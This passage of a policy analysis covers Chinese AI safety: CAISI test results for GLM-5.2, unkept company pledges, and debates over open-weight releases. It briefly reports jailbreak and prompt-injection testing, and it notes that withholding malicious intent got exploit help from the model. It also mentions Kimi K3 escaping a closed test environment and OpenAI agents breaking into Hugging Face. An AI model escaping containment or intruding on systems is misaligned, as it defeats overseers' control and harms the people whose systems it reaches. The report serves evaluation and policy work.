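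| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building attacks on known browser flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (difficult hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

The results on safeguards were mixed. CAISI wrote 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated malicious purpose, so a criminal could have gotten its help by not mentioning his intentions. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

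Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. None of the publicly available attacks that hijack an agent through instructions hidden in emails or documents worked on it.

The comparison is limited because CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary users face but did not test GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, which may have filters too. The test is therefore a fair measure of what a person can do with the downloaded model, but less so of how careful Z.ai is with its customers. The downloaded model is also more dangerous than its scores suggest, because a skilled user can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

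NIST reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the joint British and American test. In the same test, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench and on average reached only step 11 of the simulated network attack. In August, Kimi K3 also got out of a closed test environment at the British institute, researchers told Reuters. The institute has also found that open-weight models are catching up with closed models in hacking ability, which leaves defenders little time to prepare, according to Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026).

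Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models since January 2025. In one of them, a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The article, by a former State Department official, argues that American developers test rigorously and publish extensive documentation, but "Chinese developers do neither". He wants Washington to use such tests to justify restrictions and to "degrade" China's AI developers, so Chinese companies have good reason to distrust the testing.

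CAISI has a mandate to look for faults in Chinese models, but American bias cannot account for the basic finding that these models give too much help to attackers. CAICT reached a similar conclusion about Chinese coding models with its own tests, and CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes results that favour Z.ai.

### Company pledges and what became of them

Chinese companies have signed several safety pledges. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, which include a promise to publish a safety framework. According to AI Frontiers, none of the three had fulfilled its pledge by October 2025.

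In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that closely resembled the Seoul text. The updated version from WAIC in July 2025 had a little more on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not sign it. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on agent safety.

Western companies have a better, though imperfect, record of publishing the promised frameworks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had them by the time AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had complied. AI Frontiers still calls compliance around the world "patchy", and Colville, who is skeptical of Chinese claims about safety, writes that many frontier companies have abandoned their summit promises. Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to check. The harder promise is to hold back a model whose risks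 remain too high, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has kept it.

GLM-5.2 suggests that the pledge had changed little at Z.ai two years after Seoul. The company advertised the model's coding ability but published no results on its hacking ability or safeguards, CAISI found. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which did publish a framework and test results, had not signed the pledge in Seoul.

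### Decisions that carried a cost

Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

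The delay gave defenders a head start, and Z.ai published its test scores this time. But Z.ai gave up little by waiting two weeks, and it had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people used the weights once they were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary safeguards with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

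In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability it had reduced by removing data related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. This kind of safeguard suits open-weight models because a user can't just switch it off, though someone with enough data and skill could train the ability back in.

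Moonshot's motives are harder to judge. It made the announcement about a week after Beijing proposed to ban exports of AI that generates malicious code, so it may have been preparing for the new rules. The model is still better at hacking than its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims only to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed American models, the limit will rise every time an American company releases a stronger one.

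The same month, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, set up a department for alignment and preparedness, whose head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, the department's work includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Seed is reportedly the first Chinese frontier laboratory to create a separate department of this kind. Other laboratories mostly leave such work to their general compliance staff.

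ByteDance's Seed team planned to hire ten safety researchers and promised them computing resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. If ByteDance keeps that promise, it will be a considerable commitment, because China is short of advanced chips. Ten people is a small team, however, and the announcement does not say whether they can stop a release. People at Seed reportedly think safety will determine whether companies can use AI on a large scale. This commercial motive may last longer than a wish to please the authorities.

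All three decisions came in the second half of 2026, after more capable models and several AI break-ins had made the danger easier to see. They weaken the claim that Chinese companies talk about frontier risks but do nothing about them. But they concern cyberattacks much more than biology or loss of control, and a company can expect its customers to care about cyberattacks.

### The dispute over open-weight models

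China has the most to lose from caution over open-weight releases. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the Stanford researcher Graham Webster writes that free downloads put Chinese developers' technology into products around the world, attract investors and talent, and undercut expensive American rivals. Open release also suits companies that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. But nobody can recall a model after its release or see how others use it.

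Open-weight models have safety benefits too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the site's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American models hindered their work. Defenders can also inspect open-weight models and adapt them to their own systems, including old ones that receive little attention.

Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop companies from releasing weights. He infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable, and he suggests several reasons:

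- The party already controls the domestic internet tightly, so a downloaded model is unlikely to help dissidents much.
- China was already vulnerable to foreign hackers, and a better model helps only those who also have the skill and resources to use it.
- Officials may think that other measures, such as removing dangerous material from training data, are enough to deal with biological and chemical risks.
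- Chinese models are roughly six months behind American ones, so the Americans will probably run into any new danger first.

The last reason makes sense only if someone in China is watching for the danger and can act within those six months. It also becomes weaker as the gap shrinks.

If Webster is right, the open releases do not prove that China is indifferent to catastrophic risk. The British and American institutes published their findings on Kimi K3's weak safeguards four days before the planned release of its weights, which went ahead. But Kimi K3 scored well below the best American models in the same tests, so an official who took the risk seriously could still have allowed the release.

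Colville's 2025 argument that Xi's public support for open source made a change of course impossible now looks too strong. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, Reuters reported in July 2026 that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including by barring public release. Laboratory leaders told Graylin at WAIC that they felt no government pressure to close their models, so either the discussions had not reached them or officials were considering narrower limits.

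Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a three-level system. Companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed something similar, with a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI. They point out that China has no adequate way to assess these models or track their spread, Concordia AI reports.

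The registration system that began with the draft export controls on 16 October is not such a review. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for open release and use abroad, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster (The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026)). MiniMax said its registration covered some recent and forthcoming models (Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*).

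Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) reports that the export registration form covers the exporter, recipient, destination, technology, purpose and estimated value. Since the procedure collects only this information and takes less than a week, it probably doesn't test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. However, the government could demand such a test at this stage.

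### Evidence that would settle the dispute

A compulsory test for catastrophic risk before release would be the clearest sign that official concern affects what regulators and developers do. It would have to cover models that companies publish for download, since China's existing assessment applies only to public services and focuses on content. The planned mandatory standard for AI agents would not fill this gap unless its drafters add tests of the underlying models. Regulators would also need to say which results would block a release and name the models that failed.

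It would be even stronger evidence if regulators delayed a release because of biological, cyber or control risks. They showed in 2023 that they were willing to delay Chinese chatbots, but they were finishing general rules on generative AI, not responding to a dangerous capability. No intervention over such risks is public, but officials may have intervened privately since then, and a company that dropped a model at their request could easily call it a business decision.

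The same standard is hard for the United States to meet. The US government has no compulsory licensing of frontier models either, and most American restraint has come from companies. Its June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models came closer to the kind of intervention that sceptics want from China, though it lasted less than three weeks.

Keeping a dangerous model closed after a competitor has released a similar one would be good evidence that a developer's stated concern affects what it does. Neither Z.ai's two-week pause nor Moonshot's filtering of its training data went that far. ByteDance could provide evidence sooner by publishing its new department's results on biological risks, including any unfavorable to the company.

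If Beijing starts to review open-weight models, its criteria will matter as much as any delay. The draft export controls' thresholds for large models could all serve to protect valuable technology. A rule that blocked a small, cheap model for giving useful help with a pathogen would be much harder to explain as industrial policy.
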